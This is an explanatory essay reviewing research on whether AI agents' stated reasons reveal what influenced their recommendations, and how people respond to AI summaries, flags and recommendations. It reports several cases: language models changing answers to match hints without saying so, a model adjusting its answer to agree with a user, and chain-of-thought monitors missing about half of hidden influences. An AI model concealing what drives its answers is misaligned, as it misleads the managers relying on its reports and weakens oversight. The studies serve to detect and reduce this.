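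Detection improved when the model could use the detail only by reasoning through several steps. Duzan and Stickland replaced a direct remark about an airline with a chain of facts scattered through the prompt. One company operated the airline under licence, another handled its ground services, and so on until the last, which had paid a fine for withholding overtime pay. The model had to write out the links to connect the airline with the fine. Detection rose from 12% to 51% on the remarks they could convert this way.

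The result suggests that a reader can trust a chain of thought more when the agent needs several steps to reach its answer. An agent that has to combine clauses from three contracts to work out a supplier's true price will probably write down the steps, but a preference for a famous name requires no steps and may not appear in the text. Even with the chains, the monitor missed about half the changes. Most models needed six links before they depended on written reasoning, while the two strongest Claude models in the test needed fifteen, so more capable models may be able to do still more without writing it down.

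### What counts as a mention

All of these percentages depend on deciding whether a text mentions an influence, which is harder than it sounds. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) applied three classifiers to the same 10,276 answers, all of which had changed to match a hint.

| Classifier | Overall | When the hint was an expert's opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword patterns | 74.4% | 96.8% |
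| Keyword patterns, then a panel of three language models | 82.6% | 97.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, asked whether the hint was a reason for the answer | 69.7% | 53.9% |

The figures are the share of answers that each classifier counted as faithful. The classifiers disagreed most when the prompt attributed the hinted answer to an expert, such as a professor. A chain of thought might mention that the professor suggests B, then work through the question and reach B without relying on the suggestion. Keyword matching detects the mention of the professor, but Claude Sonnet 4 finds no sign that the professor's opinion was a reason for the answer. Of 2,034 answers to prompts with an expert hint, the keyword-and-panel method alone counted 883 as faithful, and Claude Sonnet 4 alone counted 2.

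The choice of classifier also changed how the models ranked. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of 12 under the keyword-and-panel method and seventh under Claude Sonnet 4, while OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third. A buyer therefore can't compare two agents by their published faithfulness scores unless the same classifier produced both. Still, under all three classifiers, at least 17% of the answers did not acknowledge the hint. The stricter standard is more useful to a manager choosing a supplier, who needs to know what the agent relied on. If "B sponsors a football club" only appears in a list of facts about B, the manager can't tell that the sponsorship won B the contract.

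Results also depend on which text the classifier reads. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young studied 10,506 cases where a model's answer matched a misleading hint, searching for keywords separately in the chain of thought and in the final answer. The keywords appeared only in the chain of thought in 55.4% of cases, in both texts in 32.4%, only in the final answer in 0.5%, and in neither in 11.8%. GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in none of its 819 final answers, although 93% of its chains of thought contained the keywords.

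The 55.4% may be too high, since words on the search list such as "source" and "consistent" can appear in a long chain of thought for unrelated reasons. But the imbalance is too large for such matches to explain fully. A manager who sees only the agent's final paragraph will miss influences that they could have found in the full chain of thought.

### Training models to state their influences

Since instructions often fail, some researchers train models to produce more faithful reasons. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, turned the counterfactual test into a training exercise:

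1. They add a hint to a question, such as a professor's opinion, and run the model with and without it.
2. A second model, the simulator, reads the answer and chain of thought from the run with the hint, and predicts what the model answered without it.
3. If the prediction is wrong, the chain of thought was a poor guide to what the hint did. The model being trained rewrites it to state the hint's influence, and tries again until the simulator predicts correctly or ten attempts have failed.
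4. Training makes the successful versions more likely and the failed ones less likely. The cycle then repeats, up to six times.

A model could cheat by blaming every answer on the hint. Hase and Potts therefore score the results with a measure that also penalises false confessions:

score = √(share of real influences detected × share of uninfluenced answers correctly cleared)

A model that always reported an influence would detect every real one but wrongly flag every uninfluenced answer, so it would score zero. Training raised the score by about 35 points. On questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the share of real influences detected rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. The best results from prompting alone were 25 points lower for one model and 35 points lower for another.

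In one example, a user asks whether it was wrong to eat her husband's last doughnut, and suggests that it wasn't. Before training, the model agreed and argued that the offence was minor. After training, it argued that eating the doughnut was wrong, then wrote "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective" and answered that it wasn't. The user's opinion still influenced the answer, but the reasoning now showed this. That is useful in an agent that makes recommendations, because a manager who sees such a sentence can disregard the advice.

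The improvement carried over to new hints in favour of an answer, but hardly at all to hints against one. In a test on general-knowledge questions, the score for favourable hints rose from 34% to 72%, while the score for unfavourable ones rose from 53% to 57%. This matters because an agent rejects many options before it recommends one, and a stray negative remark could eliminate a bidder just as the unreadable price list eliminated Supplier D. When Hase and Potts trained models on varied follow-up questions instead of planted hints, the simulator's accuracy rose by only about 2 points. Neither kind of training improved results on the other task. The models seem to have learned to report certain kinds of influence, not to explain themselves in general.

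Training also can't replace a design in which ordinary code computes the ranking from recorded scores. Such a design doesn't show why the model gave a bid a 7, but training may help with that.

### Evidence from inside the model

In addition to testing inputs and outputs, researchers can examine and change the internal calculations of an open-weight model. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and at each layer it represents every word or word fragment as a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. Researchers can often find a pattern in these numbers that corresponds to a concept, such as gender. They call the pattern a direction because a list of numbers can be pictured as a point in space, and changing the concept as moving that point one way or the other.

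To find a direction, researchers collect activations for two sets of texts that differ in the concept, average each set and subtract one average from the other. They scale the result to length 1 and call it u. To neutralise the concept in a new list of activations v, Karvonen and Marks use this formula:

v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

Here v · u measures how far v lies along the direction u, and b is the midpoint between the two groups. The formula changes v's position along u to b and leaves the rest of v unchanged.

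An example with two numbers instead of thousands shows how this works. Suppose résumés with men's names average (4, 1) and those with women's names average (2, 1). The difference is (2, 0), so u is (1, 0) and b is 3. A new résumé has activations (4.5, 7). Its position along u is 4.5, which is 1.5 above the midpoint, so the formula changes it to (3, 7). The first number no longer signals gender, and the second, which might represent work experience, stays the same. (Karvonen and Marks also adjust for how much each number normally varies.)

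Karvonen and Marks found their race and gender directions using invented scenarios, then applied the formula at every layer as the models processed real résumés. Gaps in interview rates of up to 11 percentage points usually fell below 1 point and always below 2.5. Overall acceptance rates changed by at most 1.8 points in tests where the models were already unbiased. Scores on a general-knowledge test dropped by less than half a point for two models and by 1.1 and 3.7 points for two others.

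This kind of intervention can distinguish between explanations when swapping words can't. Karvonen and Marks removed names from some résumés and added membership of a college alumni group. Models favoured candidates linked to Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory. The colleges also differ in prestige and other ways, so the swap alone couldn't establish that race was responsible. But Karvonen and Marks had derived the race direction from unrelated scenarios that didn't mention colleges, and neutralising it greatly reduced the gap, which is good evidence that the models were inferring race from the college and using it.

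Removing a direction doesn't always change a model's recommendations as expected. *Fair on the Surface?* (2026) describes tests on language models that recommend items to users. Removing the gender direction made the models' internal activations less sensitive to gender, but the gender differences in their recommendations didn't shrink correspondingly, and in some conditions they grew. The models may represent gender in several ways, or the removal may disrupt other calculations. So if a recommendation stays the same after researchers remove a direction, they can't conclude that the concept had no influence.

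Tripathy and Buckmann instead added a direction. Their mortgage model approved Black-sounding and White-sounding names at almost the same rate, but the average internal difference between the two groups grew through nearly all the layers. When they added a magnified version of this difference to the middle layers, the model rejected almost all of 32 applications with White-sounding names that it had previously approved. The reverse intervention had little effect. A second model responded most strongly in the opposite direction, and a third gave no reliable result.

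Tripathy and Buckmann conclude that checking outputs isn't enough. Their evidence shows that the model could use race but not that it did, because they magnified the signal as much as 40 times, which no ordinary application would do. For the prompts they tested, the near-equal approval rates are better evidence of how the model treated applicants. Still, the hidden signal suggests that a different prompt might bring out the bias, as happened when Karvonen and Marks added details about the company.

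Other researchers train a small program, called a probe, to predict something from a model's activations without changing them. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, did this for three small open-weight models answering questions with hints. They used only cases in which a keyword search found no mention of the hint in the chain of thought. A probe applied before the model had written anything predicted whether the hint would change the answer. It did about as well as GPT-5-nano did after reading the complete chain of thought, and a probe applied at the end did better. GPT-5-nano is a small model, and a stronger one might match the later probe, but it could not give a warning before there was any text to read.

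The timing of a probe affects what it can establish. *Why2Speak* (2026) points out that activations at the end of a chain of thought may contain information copied from the explanation the model has just written. If a probe there agrees with the stated reason, it may only be detecting the text. A probe applied before the reasoning starts avoids this problem but can miss decisions that form later. In the system *Why2Speak* examined, the decision formed late in the chain of thought.

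A manager can't use any of this directly. The activations for one recommendation would fill many pages with unlabelled numbers, and a direction or probe exists only for a concept that someone thought to look for. Tripathy and Buckmann tried a tool meant to break activations into readable features, and it found none for race, even though adding the race direction could reverse decisions. These methods also require access to the model's internal numbers, which the developers of the leading commercial models keep private. At best, the developer could run a probe and show the manager a line such as "supplier's fame: probable influence". The manager would then need to find out how often that probe is wrong by changing the supplier's name and running the agent again.

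## Experiments comparing information with recommendations

Tests on models don't include the person who reads the advice. In the experiments below, people made decisions using information or a recommendation. In most of these experiments, the aid they received was sometimes wrong.

In 2001, Sarter and Schroeder had 27 pilots fly 20 simulated approaches in which ice built up on the aircraft. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a status display that showed the icing condition, and nine had a command display that showed how to respond to it. Both displays helped when the aid was right, but pilots using either display did worse than unaided pilots when it was wrong. The drop in performance was especially large with the command display and in unfamiliar icing conditions. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays are the better choice in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable.

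A likely reason is that pilots who read a wrong status report still have to work out a response, which gives them a chance to notice that something doesn't fit, while pilots given a wrong command can follow it without that step. The experiment had only nine pilots in each group, so it is better evidence for the direction of the difference than for its size.

### Eighteen experiments on automation

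Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 such experiments, including the icing one, in a 2014 meta-analysis. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation. A system counted as more automated if it did more of the work at one of the four stages, from acquiring information to carrying out an action, or if it took on a later stage. Because the original papers seldom reported effect sizes, the team ranked the conditions within each experiment and used Kendall's tau, which measures how well two rankings agree:

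tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

Suppose an experiment compares three degrees of automation, which make three pairs. If performance improves at every step, all three pairs agree and tau is 1. If the most automated system comes second instead of first, two pairs agree and one disagrees, so tau is (2 − 1) ÷ 3, or 0.33. If performance worsens at every step, tau is −1. An adjusted formula handles ties, which the team recorded whenever two conditions didn't differ significantly.

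| Outcome as automation increases | Average tau | Experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance, with the automation working | +.509 | 16 |
| Performance after the automation fails | −.337 | 9 |
| Situation awareness | −.294 | 11 |
| Workload, as people rated it | −.242 | 12 |

More automation improved results in normal operation and tended to reduce effort. But people had less situation awareness, meaning a grasp of what the system and its surroundings were doing, and they coped worse when they had to take over.

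Harm was most likely when automation moved from analysing information to selecting actions, which is also where a summary becomes a recommendation. In the six experiments that crossed this boundary, tau rose to +.68 for routine performance and fell to −.90 for performance after a failure. The second figure is less reliable than it looks, because only two of the six experiments appear to have measured performance after a failure, and members of the meta-analysis team had run both.

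"Failure" here also means a complete breakdown, after which people had to do the task by hand. For the cleaning contract, that would be like losing the agent after taking its advice for several years, then having to compare twenty bids unaided. Onnasch and colleagues counted following a wrong recommendation separately, under situation awareness, where five experiments showed a loss, four showed no effect and two showed a gain.

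### The same output as a flag or a recommendation

A status display and a command display differ in content as well as form. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) kept the model's output the same and changed only how they presented it.

The researchers recruited 438 clinicians and 516 other people to read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis line. Each call concerned a man in a mental health emergency, and the researchers varied his race and religion at random. Participants had to send either medical help or the police, and were told to choose the police only if they believed the man might turn violent.

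Some participants received no AI advice. Others received advice from an unbiased language model, or from one the researchers had trained to suggest calling the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. Half of the AI groups saw a recommendation, such as "our model thinks you should call for police help". The other half saw a flag for risk of violence in exactly the cases where the model would have recommended calling the police.

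Without AI advice, participants showed no significant bias. With biased recommendations, clinicians' odds of calling the police were 1.54 times as high for African-American men as for white men, and 1.49 times as high for Muslim men as for men whose religion the summary didn't mention. For the other participants, the ratios were 1.55 and 1.72, respectively. Multiplying the odds by 1.54 would raise a 30% chance of a police call to about 40%. With biased flags, none of these gaps was significant.

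The next table shows how much the model's output affected the odds of calling the police. A figure of 1 means no effect.

| | Recommendation, unbiased model | Recommendation, biased model | Flag, unbiased model | Flag, biased model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 2.74 | 2.82 | 1.57 | 0.87 |
| Others | 2.87 | 3.82 | 1.18 | 0.99 |

Flags protected people from the biased model largely because they had so little influence on decisions. Even when the model was unbiased, its flags had only a modest effect on clinicians and no significant effect on anyone else. A purchasing agent that writes "B: risk of missed shifts" instead of "don't hire B" may therefore do less damage when it is wrong, but the manager may also overlook a correct warning.

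### When the recommendation helped

In emergency medicine, a recommendation did better. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 35 medical providers from six US healthcare organisations on 12 simulated cases of injured patients, based on real ones at a children's hospital. In each case, the provider heard a spoken report of the patient's condition lasting about 90 seconds, and had until 30 seconds after it ended to decide which of several treatments the patient needed. The researchers scored only the decisions about blood transfusion and brain surgery.

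In three cases, providers had no AI support. In another three, a display collected the patient's details as the voice reported them and highlighted abnormal ones. In the other six, the display also gave risk estimates and two recommendations at the end. Nine of the 12 recommendations each provider could receive were correct. Mastrianni and colleagues analysed 816 decisions after excluding one person who had technical trouble.

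| Comparison | Odds ratio for a correct decision | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Information and recommendation, against no support | 1.80 | 1.21 to 2.70 |
| Information alone, against no support | 1.26 | 0.79 to 1.98 |
| Information and recommendation, against information alone | 1.44 | 0.96 to 2.14 |

Only the first difference is significant. The last interval includes both no difference and a doubling of the odds, so the experiment does not establish that the recommendation worked better than the information. With three cases per provider, the experiment could also easily have missed a moderate benefit from information, so the middle row does not show that information is useless.

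Another reason for doubt is that providers often decided while the voice was still talking, before any recommendation appeared. In 134 of the 408 decisions that came with a recommendation, they moved on to the next case before seeing it. Among the recommendations they did see, correct ones led to 15 switches from a wrong answer to a right one, and incorrect ones led to only two switches from right to wrong.

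Providers who settled on their final answer before the report ended were right 64% of the time in the recommendation cases and 55% of the time in the information-only cases, although the display was the same up to that point. Part of this gap exists because providers who later corrected a wrong answer are not counted as early deciders. But 15 corrections are too few to explain the whole gap, so some of the apparent benefit of recommendations may be due to chance.

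Eighteen providers said they had considered the recommendations, and twelve said they had ignored them. One emergency physician valued even a wrong recommendation because "it forces me to stop and think". A surgical resident worried that they would be afraid to contradict the AI in a real emergency. Mastrianni and colleagues suggest that the late recommendations worked as a check on decisions people had already made, a less forceful role than that of a cockpit command.

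### Giving people the reason without the answer

A company that hires cleaners every few years may also care whether its managers get better at choosing. Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, measured learning as well as immediate results. Participants decided which of two meals contained more of a nutrient such as fat or protein. For each fact about nutrition, they answered one question before receiving help, one with help, and one afterwards.

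The researchers tested three kinds of AI help in separate experiments, with 251, 268 and 221 people. They measured the gain in accuracy as a share of the possible improvement. For example, someone who goes from 50% right to 67% right has gained 17 of a possible 50 points, or 0.34. The last column gives the same people's later gain on questions where they had received no AI help and had only been told whether their answer was correct.

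| AI help | Gain with help | Gain afterwards | Gain afterwards without AI help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Own answer first, then recommendation and explanation | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Explanation only | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.14 |

All three kinds of help improved the immediate decision. Only the explanation without a recommendation produced significantly more learning than the simple message, and Gajos and Mamykina found the same result when they repeated that experiment with new participants. People who had to work out which meal the explanation supported apparently remembered the fact. Asking people for their own answer first didn't have this effect, perhaps because they then just accepted or rejected the AI's answer.

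The comparison has weaknesses. No single experiment compared explanations alone with explanations plus recommendations, and the screen drew more attention to the explanation when it appeared alone. The AI was also always right, so the experiments did not measure overreliance. People who enjoy hard thinking learned more from explanations alone (0.39, against 0.26 for those who enjoy it less), so a busy or reluctant manager might gain less.

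The task was also unusually well suited to explanations. If one of two meals contains avocado, the explanation "Avocados are a significant source of fat" almost reveals the answer. By contrast, no single fact settles a choice between a cheap supplier and a reliable one.

### An explanation can act as a recommendation

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) gave 162 people 15 answers, such as where a study took place or what it found, that an AI had supposedly extracted from three articles on threatened species. The researchers had replaced about 30% of the answers with plausible false ones. Participants had to mark each answer correct or incorrect. A third of them could open the full article, a third saw the three paragraphs most relevant to the answer, and a third read an explanation from a language model.

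| | Full article | Retrieved passages | Model's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Judgements that were right | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Average time per correct judgement | 46 seconds | 33 seconds | 25 seconds |

Since 70% of the answers were correct, people with explanations accepted too many. Overall accuracy didn't differ significantly, which hides a large difference in the kind of mistake. If exactly 30% of the answers were wrong, the averages imply that:

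share of wrong answers accepted = (share accepted − share judged rightly + 0.3) ÷ 0.6

By this calculation, the explanation group accepted (0.865 − 0.808 + 0.3) ÷ 0.6, or about 60%, of the wrong answers. The figure is 26% for people with the full article and 19% for people with passages. The explanation group made up for its missed errors by accepting about 98% of the correct answers, compared with 91% and 84% in the other groups.

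The instructions may have made matters worse by telling participants that the explanation came from a different AI that would check the answer. The researchers had told that model to justify the answer it was given, although it sometimes objected to a false one. Participants therefore had reason to treat a defence of the answer as an independent check. A recommending agent that writes its own supporting paragraph can create the same impression.

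Participants in this experiment checked extracted facts and did not choose among actions. The results therefore bear directly on whether a manager will catch a wrong price in the agent's notes, but only indirectly on whether the manager will notice that the agent gave price too much weight. Explanations had a larger effect for lists and summaries than for short facts such as a location. This is a bad sign for recommendations, which are even harder to check, though the comparison was exploratory. Passages also had a drawback, because people who saw them rejected more correct answers.

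### Summaries also steer people

A summary is still not neutral. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) asked 278 people whether they would buy four products for a friend: a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and rubbish bags. Participants first saw the seller's description. Half then read an AI summary followed by customer reviews, and half read the reviews first. After each step, they rated the product and their likelihood of buying it on five-point scales.

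The summaries came from Amazon, but the researchers edited them to make a positive and a negative version of each. For example, they changed "easy to use" to "difficult to use". The reviews could also be positive or negative, so the summary sometimes contradicted them.

On average, a summary moved people's attitude to the product by 0.64 points in the direction of the summary's tone. According to the researchers' statistical model, a negative summary lowered the rating of someone with an average prior opinion by about 1.5 points if it came before the reviews and 0.6 if it came after. A positive summary raised it by only 0.3 and 0.2 respectively. Some of the difference between positive and negative summaries is probably because the sellers' descriptions had already given many people a good opinion of the product, which left little room to raise it.

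Reading the sources helped to undo the effect. When the summary and the reviews conflicted, the reviews moved people about twice as far as the summary did, and their influence was similar whether people read them before or after the summary. Participants said they found the reviews more useful, even in some cases where the summary had influenced them more. So a manager's belief that the bids decided the matter is weak evidence that the agent's summary didn't decide it.

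Summaries can influence people without adding any facts. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), the summaries contained only information from headlines and snippets that people without a summary also saw. Repeating some of that information in a confident paragraph seems to have been enough to shift attitudes. Extra reading doesn't explain the shift, because people with and without summaries spent similar amounts of time reading.

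Real summaries also change the tone of their sources by accident. Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025) found in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* that language models changed the sentiment of a text in 26% of cases. They then had 70 people read either product reviews or AI summaries of them. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, people who read the summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for people who read the original reviews. The difference is 32 percentage points, or a relative increase of about 62%, so the published abstract's "32% more likely" is incorrect.

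The gap isn't typical of summaries, because the researchers chose examples whose tone had changed drastically, such as from negative to positive. An earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, reports that this reversal occurred in only about 1% to 2% of Amazon review summaries, and that the most common change was from positive to neutral. The models were also small or old by the standards of 2026, so newer ones may distort tone less often. The experiment shows how a badly distorted summary can affect a buyer who doesn't read the source.

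Showing people how many others hold an opinion can also influence them. Govers, Sew and colleagues (2026), in *Narratives and Perspectives*, showed 144 people AI summaries of simulated online discussions and found that displaying the percentage of commenters who agreed made participants conform more. If a purchasing agent reports that "four of five references prefer A", the manager may treat the count as a recommendation even though the agent made none.

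An incorrect count can also benefit someone. Zhai and Ching (2026) argue that AI summaries of Amazon reviews give fake ones too much influence, because the summaries emphasize themes that many reviews share and fake reviews resemble one another more than genuine ones do. *AI Summaries Overrepresent Fake Reviews*, another version of the same research, reports that sellers who manipulated reviews gained more in sales rank than competitors after Amazon introduced the summaries. This is field data, so other differences between the sellers could explain some of the gain. The same mechanism would apply to a cleaning firm that submits ten testimonials written from one template.

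### Why the results differ

The experiments that compared information with recommendations differ in several ways at once.

| Experiment | Decision-makers | Time pressure | Reliability of the aid | When the advice appeared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarter and Schroeder | Pilots | High | Varied between approaches | During the approach |
| Adam and colleagues | Clinicians and others | No limit reported | Unbiased or deliberately biased | With the case |
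| Mastrianni and colleagues | Medical providers | About two minutes per case | 75% correct | Usually after a first answer |
| Gajos and Mamykina | Online volunteers and paid workers | No limit reported | Always correct | Before or after a first answer |
| Irons and colleagues | General public | No limit reported | 70% correct | On request, beside each answer |

Expertise doesn't explain the pattern. Wrong commands hurt trained pilots' performance, and biased recommendations swayed clinicians as well as the public. The medical providers seldom gave up a right answer for a wrong one, but most had answered before they saw the recommendation. Expertise probably helps most when experts have formed a view before seeing a recommendation.

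People under time pressure seem to hold on more to whichever came first, the AI's recommendation or their own answer. Mastrianni and colleagues describe two earlier experiments that support this. In Rastogi and colleagues' experiment, people saw an AI prediction at the start, and those with more time moved further away from wrong predictions. In Cao and colleagues' experiment, people answered before seeing the AI's recommendation, and those with more time were more willing to change their answer to match it. So a hurried person may stick with a wrong recommendation that came early or ignore a good one that came late. Neither experiment used experts, but the pattern fits both the pilots and the medical providers.

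Reliability matters because a recommendation has a benefit when it is right and a cost when it is wrong. Let r be the share of cases in which the aid is right, g the accuracy people gain in those cases by having the recommendation instead of information alone, and c the accuracy they lose in the rest. The recommendation comes out ahead when:

r × g > (1 − r) × c

We can use the figures from Irons and colleagues to estimate roughly when a recommendation helps more than the full information, if we treat the explanation as a recommendation. Compared with the full article, the explanation made people about 7 points more accurate when the answer was correct and 33 points less accurate when it was wrong. The gain and loss cancel out when r, the share of answers that are correct, is about 0.82. Below that level people did better with the article, and above it they would do better with the explanation,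 provided they behaved the same way and both kinds of mistake were equally serious. This trade-off can't appear in experiments where the AI is always right, such as the nutrition experiments.

As models improve, many tasks will pass such a threshold, and recommendations will then produce better decisions on average. But the remaining errors will be harder to catch, because people who rarely see an error have less reason to look for one. The threshold is also higher where mistakes are more harmful. If accepting a bad answer does three times as much harm as rejecting a good one, the threshold calculated from the same figures is about 93%.

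### What this implies for a recommending agent

These experiments give some support to designs that show the evidence, ask for the manager's own choice and only then show the recommendation. A manager hiring cleaners has time to wait for the recommendation, unlike staff in a trauma room. But the support is only suggestive, because people who answered first in the nutrition experiment learned nothing extra.

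Starting with a summary is also risky, because the order of reading strongly affected shoppers. The manager should therefore read the relevant pages of the leading bids before choosing. Links from scores to passages make this practical. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, people given passages were faster than people given the full article and didn't miss more errors.

A recommending agent should also disclose how often it has been wrong. It needs to report how often it misstates a source, as a summarising agent can, and its choices also need to be tested on past contracts, including cases where a good bidder was hard to find or a file wouldn't open. Even when a contract has no single right choice, the company can measure how often the agent gets a score wrong or drops a qualified bidder.

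The agent's wording also needs care because it can add judgements to a finding. "B missed nine shifts last year" is a finding, "B is unreliable" adds a standard, and "don't hire B" adds a decision about how much reliability matters. *Owning Decisions*, a philosophical paper on AI decision support, points out that systems that recommend actions have to presuppose value judgements, and that descriptive systems also contain them. If the agent keeps the three statements separate, the manager can accept the finding and reject the advice.

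None of these experiments tested the longer list of disclosures that a recommendation seems to need, such as the full option set, the weights and the reversal point. They give good reason to examine a recommendation more closely than a summary, but they don't establish that people would look more closely if they were shown a decision record. A direct test would give three groups of managers the same twenty bids, along with a summary for the first group, a bare recommendation for the second, and the recommendation with its record for the third. In some cases the agent would have dropped the best bidder or used weights that the company had rejected. The researchers could count how many managers in each group noticed.

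## Experiments on how readers use the stated reasons

A company that uses a recommending agent also has to choose which reasons, if any, to show with each recommendation. A manager who reads "hire A" could see no reasons, a paragraph in favour of A, the agent's full chain of thought, or arguments on both sides. Researchers compare these options by giving every participant an AI's answer and varying what appears beside it.

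### Measuring overreliance

Researchers measure overreliance by including some wrong answers and counting how many of them people accept. They also need to count how many right answers people reject, because someone who rejects everything never over-relies but gets no use out of the AI.

The overall rate of agreement hides both figures. Suppose two managers each review 100 recommendations, of which 70 are right and 30 are wrong.

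| | Right ones accepted | Wrong ones accepted | Agreement | Overreliance | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First manager | 70 of 70 | 10 of 30 | 80% | 33% | 90% |
| Second manager | 56 of 70 | 24 of 30 | 80% | 80% | 62% |

The first manager catches two-thirds of the agent's mistakes. The second accepts right and wrong recommendations at the same rate, so reading them doesn't help this manager tell which are wrong. If a new style of explanation raised agreement to 85%, that figure alone wouldn't show whether it had made managers more like the first or the second.

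Asking people how much they trust an agent does not show whether its explanations are faithful. Palod and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Sharma and colleagues in which people who saw an unfaithful explanation by itself rated the answer as trustworthy as an answer with a genuine explanation.

### An earlier dispute about explanations

Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's advice whether it was right or wrong. This cast doubt on the hope that explanations would reduce overreliance by exposing bad reasoning.

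In the same year, Buçinca and colleagues tested cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they can rely on a system's answer, for example by asking for their own decision first. This reduced overreliance. But *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) counts cognitive forcing among the measures that reduce overreliance without making people better at judging when to rely on AI. Someone who only becomes warier will accept fewer good recommendations as well as fewer bad ones.

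In 2023, Vasconcelos and colleagues offered a way to reconcile the findings. They argued that people check an answer when checking takes little enough effort, so an explanation can reduce overreliance if it makes checking easy. This fits Fok and Weld's argument that explanations help only when they let people verify the answer.

Experiments on lending also suggest that the kind of explanation matters. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), people accepted an average of 62.0% of wrong recommendations without an explanation, 62.5% with one based on the features of the application, and 70.9% with a predicted outcome as the explanation. A predicted outcome probably makes the recommendation more persuasive without giving the reader much to check. Cau (2025) found that counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have to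 change for the AI to give a different answer, improved accuracy on loan approvals, even though people found them harder to understand.

### When the person knows something the AI doesn't

A manager often has information that the agent lacks, such as how a firm's owner behaved on a site visit. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) tested whether showing an AI's reasoning affects how well people use such information.

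The researchers asked 752 people to play hiring managers and predict whether each candidate should get the job. Candidates had scores from 1 to 5 for education, experience and personality fit. The right answers came from a formula that weighted education at 1, experience at 1.2 and fit at 1.5. Participants studied ten past decisions to learn the pattern, then judged 20 candidates without the fit scores and 20 more with them. The AI, Gemini 2.5 Pro, never had the fit scores, and the researchers told participants this before the second 20.

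For each candidate, participants made a decision, saw the AI's recommendation and decided again. They earned 7.5 cents for each correct decision. Besides the recommendation, one group saw only a message that the AI was thinking, another read a brief account of its reasoning, and a third read a longer account in which three lines of reasoning led to the same recommendation.

| | No reasoning | Brief reasoning | Extensive reasoning |
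|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI, without fit scores | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreement with the AI, with fit scores | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Accuracy gained in the second half | 18.2 points | 16.2 points | 15.0 points |

All three groups became more accurate and agreed with the AI less once they had the fit scores. But both changes were smaller among people who saw the AI's reasoning. The brief account affected agreement about as much as the long one, so shortening the reasoning doesn't solve the problem. Asking people to decide for themselves first didn't prevent it either.

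The effect is small, since four points of agreement amount to less than one candidate in 20. The accuracy figures may also overstate the harm. The gain is accuracy in the second half minus accuracy in the first. Showing the reasoning modestly improved accuracy in the first half, when the AI was the better judge, which may account for part of the smaller gain.

Agreement still rose by about four points when people had the crucial information and by only one or two when they didn't. It had more room to rise in the second half, but agreeing was also more likely to be a mistake then.

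Chen and colleagues point out that experts might have more confidence in their own knowledge, or might find reasoning in their field's jargon even more persuasive. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) reports similar concerns from research on 228 experienced evaluators of innovation proposals. As a remedy, the agent could ask what the manager knows about each firm before finalising its recommendation, though the hiring experiment didn't test this.

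### Arguments for and against an answer

Palod and colleagues studied people who, unlike the manager in the hiring task, had almost nothing to check the AI's reasoning against. They gave high-school graduates eight answers, four of them wrong, to maths, physics and chemistry problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but seldom enough to solve the problem themselves.

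Five groups of 25 people saw answers produced by DeepSeek R1. One group saw only the answer. The other four also saw, respectively, the model's chain of thought, a summary of that chain, an argument that the answer was right, and arguments for and against the answer.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
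| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points | 53.8% |
| Chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points | 60.4% |
| Summary of the chain | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points | 56.2% |
| Argument for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points | 60.4% |

In Palod and colleagues' data, every kind of explanation widened the gap between how often people accepted right answers and how often they accepted wrong ones, and the chain of thought widened it as much as the two-sided arguments did. This is more favorable than their conclusion that chains of thought and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them. The two-sided arguments helped mainly by reducing acceptance of wrong answers, while the chain of thought increased acceptance of right ones. Two-sided arguments therefore better suit a manager who fears a bad contract more than a missed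 bargain.

The researchers also conclude that chains of thought and one-sided arguments raised "false trust", which they define as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. But by that definition, false trust was highest, at 47.3%, among people who saw no explanation. Among those who saw one, it ranged from 40.9% with two-sided arguments to 43.9% with one-sided arguments. With about 200 judgements per group, differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

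A manager's feeling of having understood the agent is a poor reason to accept its advice. Participants said the one-sided argument helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer in 83.0% of cases, compared with 56.5% for the chain of thought, even though a different model had written the argument afterwards to defend an answer it was given. Participants accepted 86.7% of the answers when they found the chain of thought helpful and 35.6% when they found it unhelpful, but they judged 55.8% of the answers correctly in the first case and 66.7% in the second.

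### Measuring whether reasons expose mistakes

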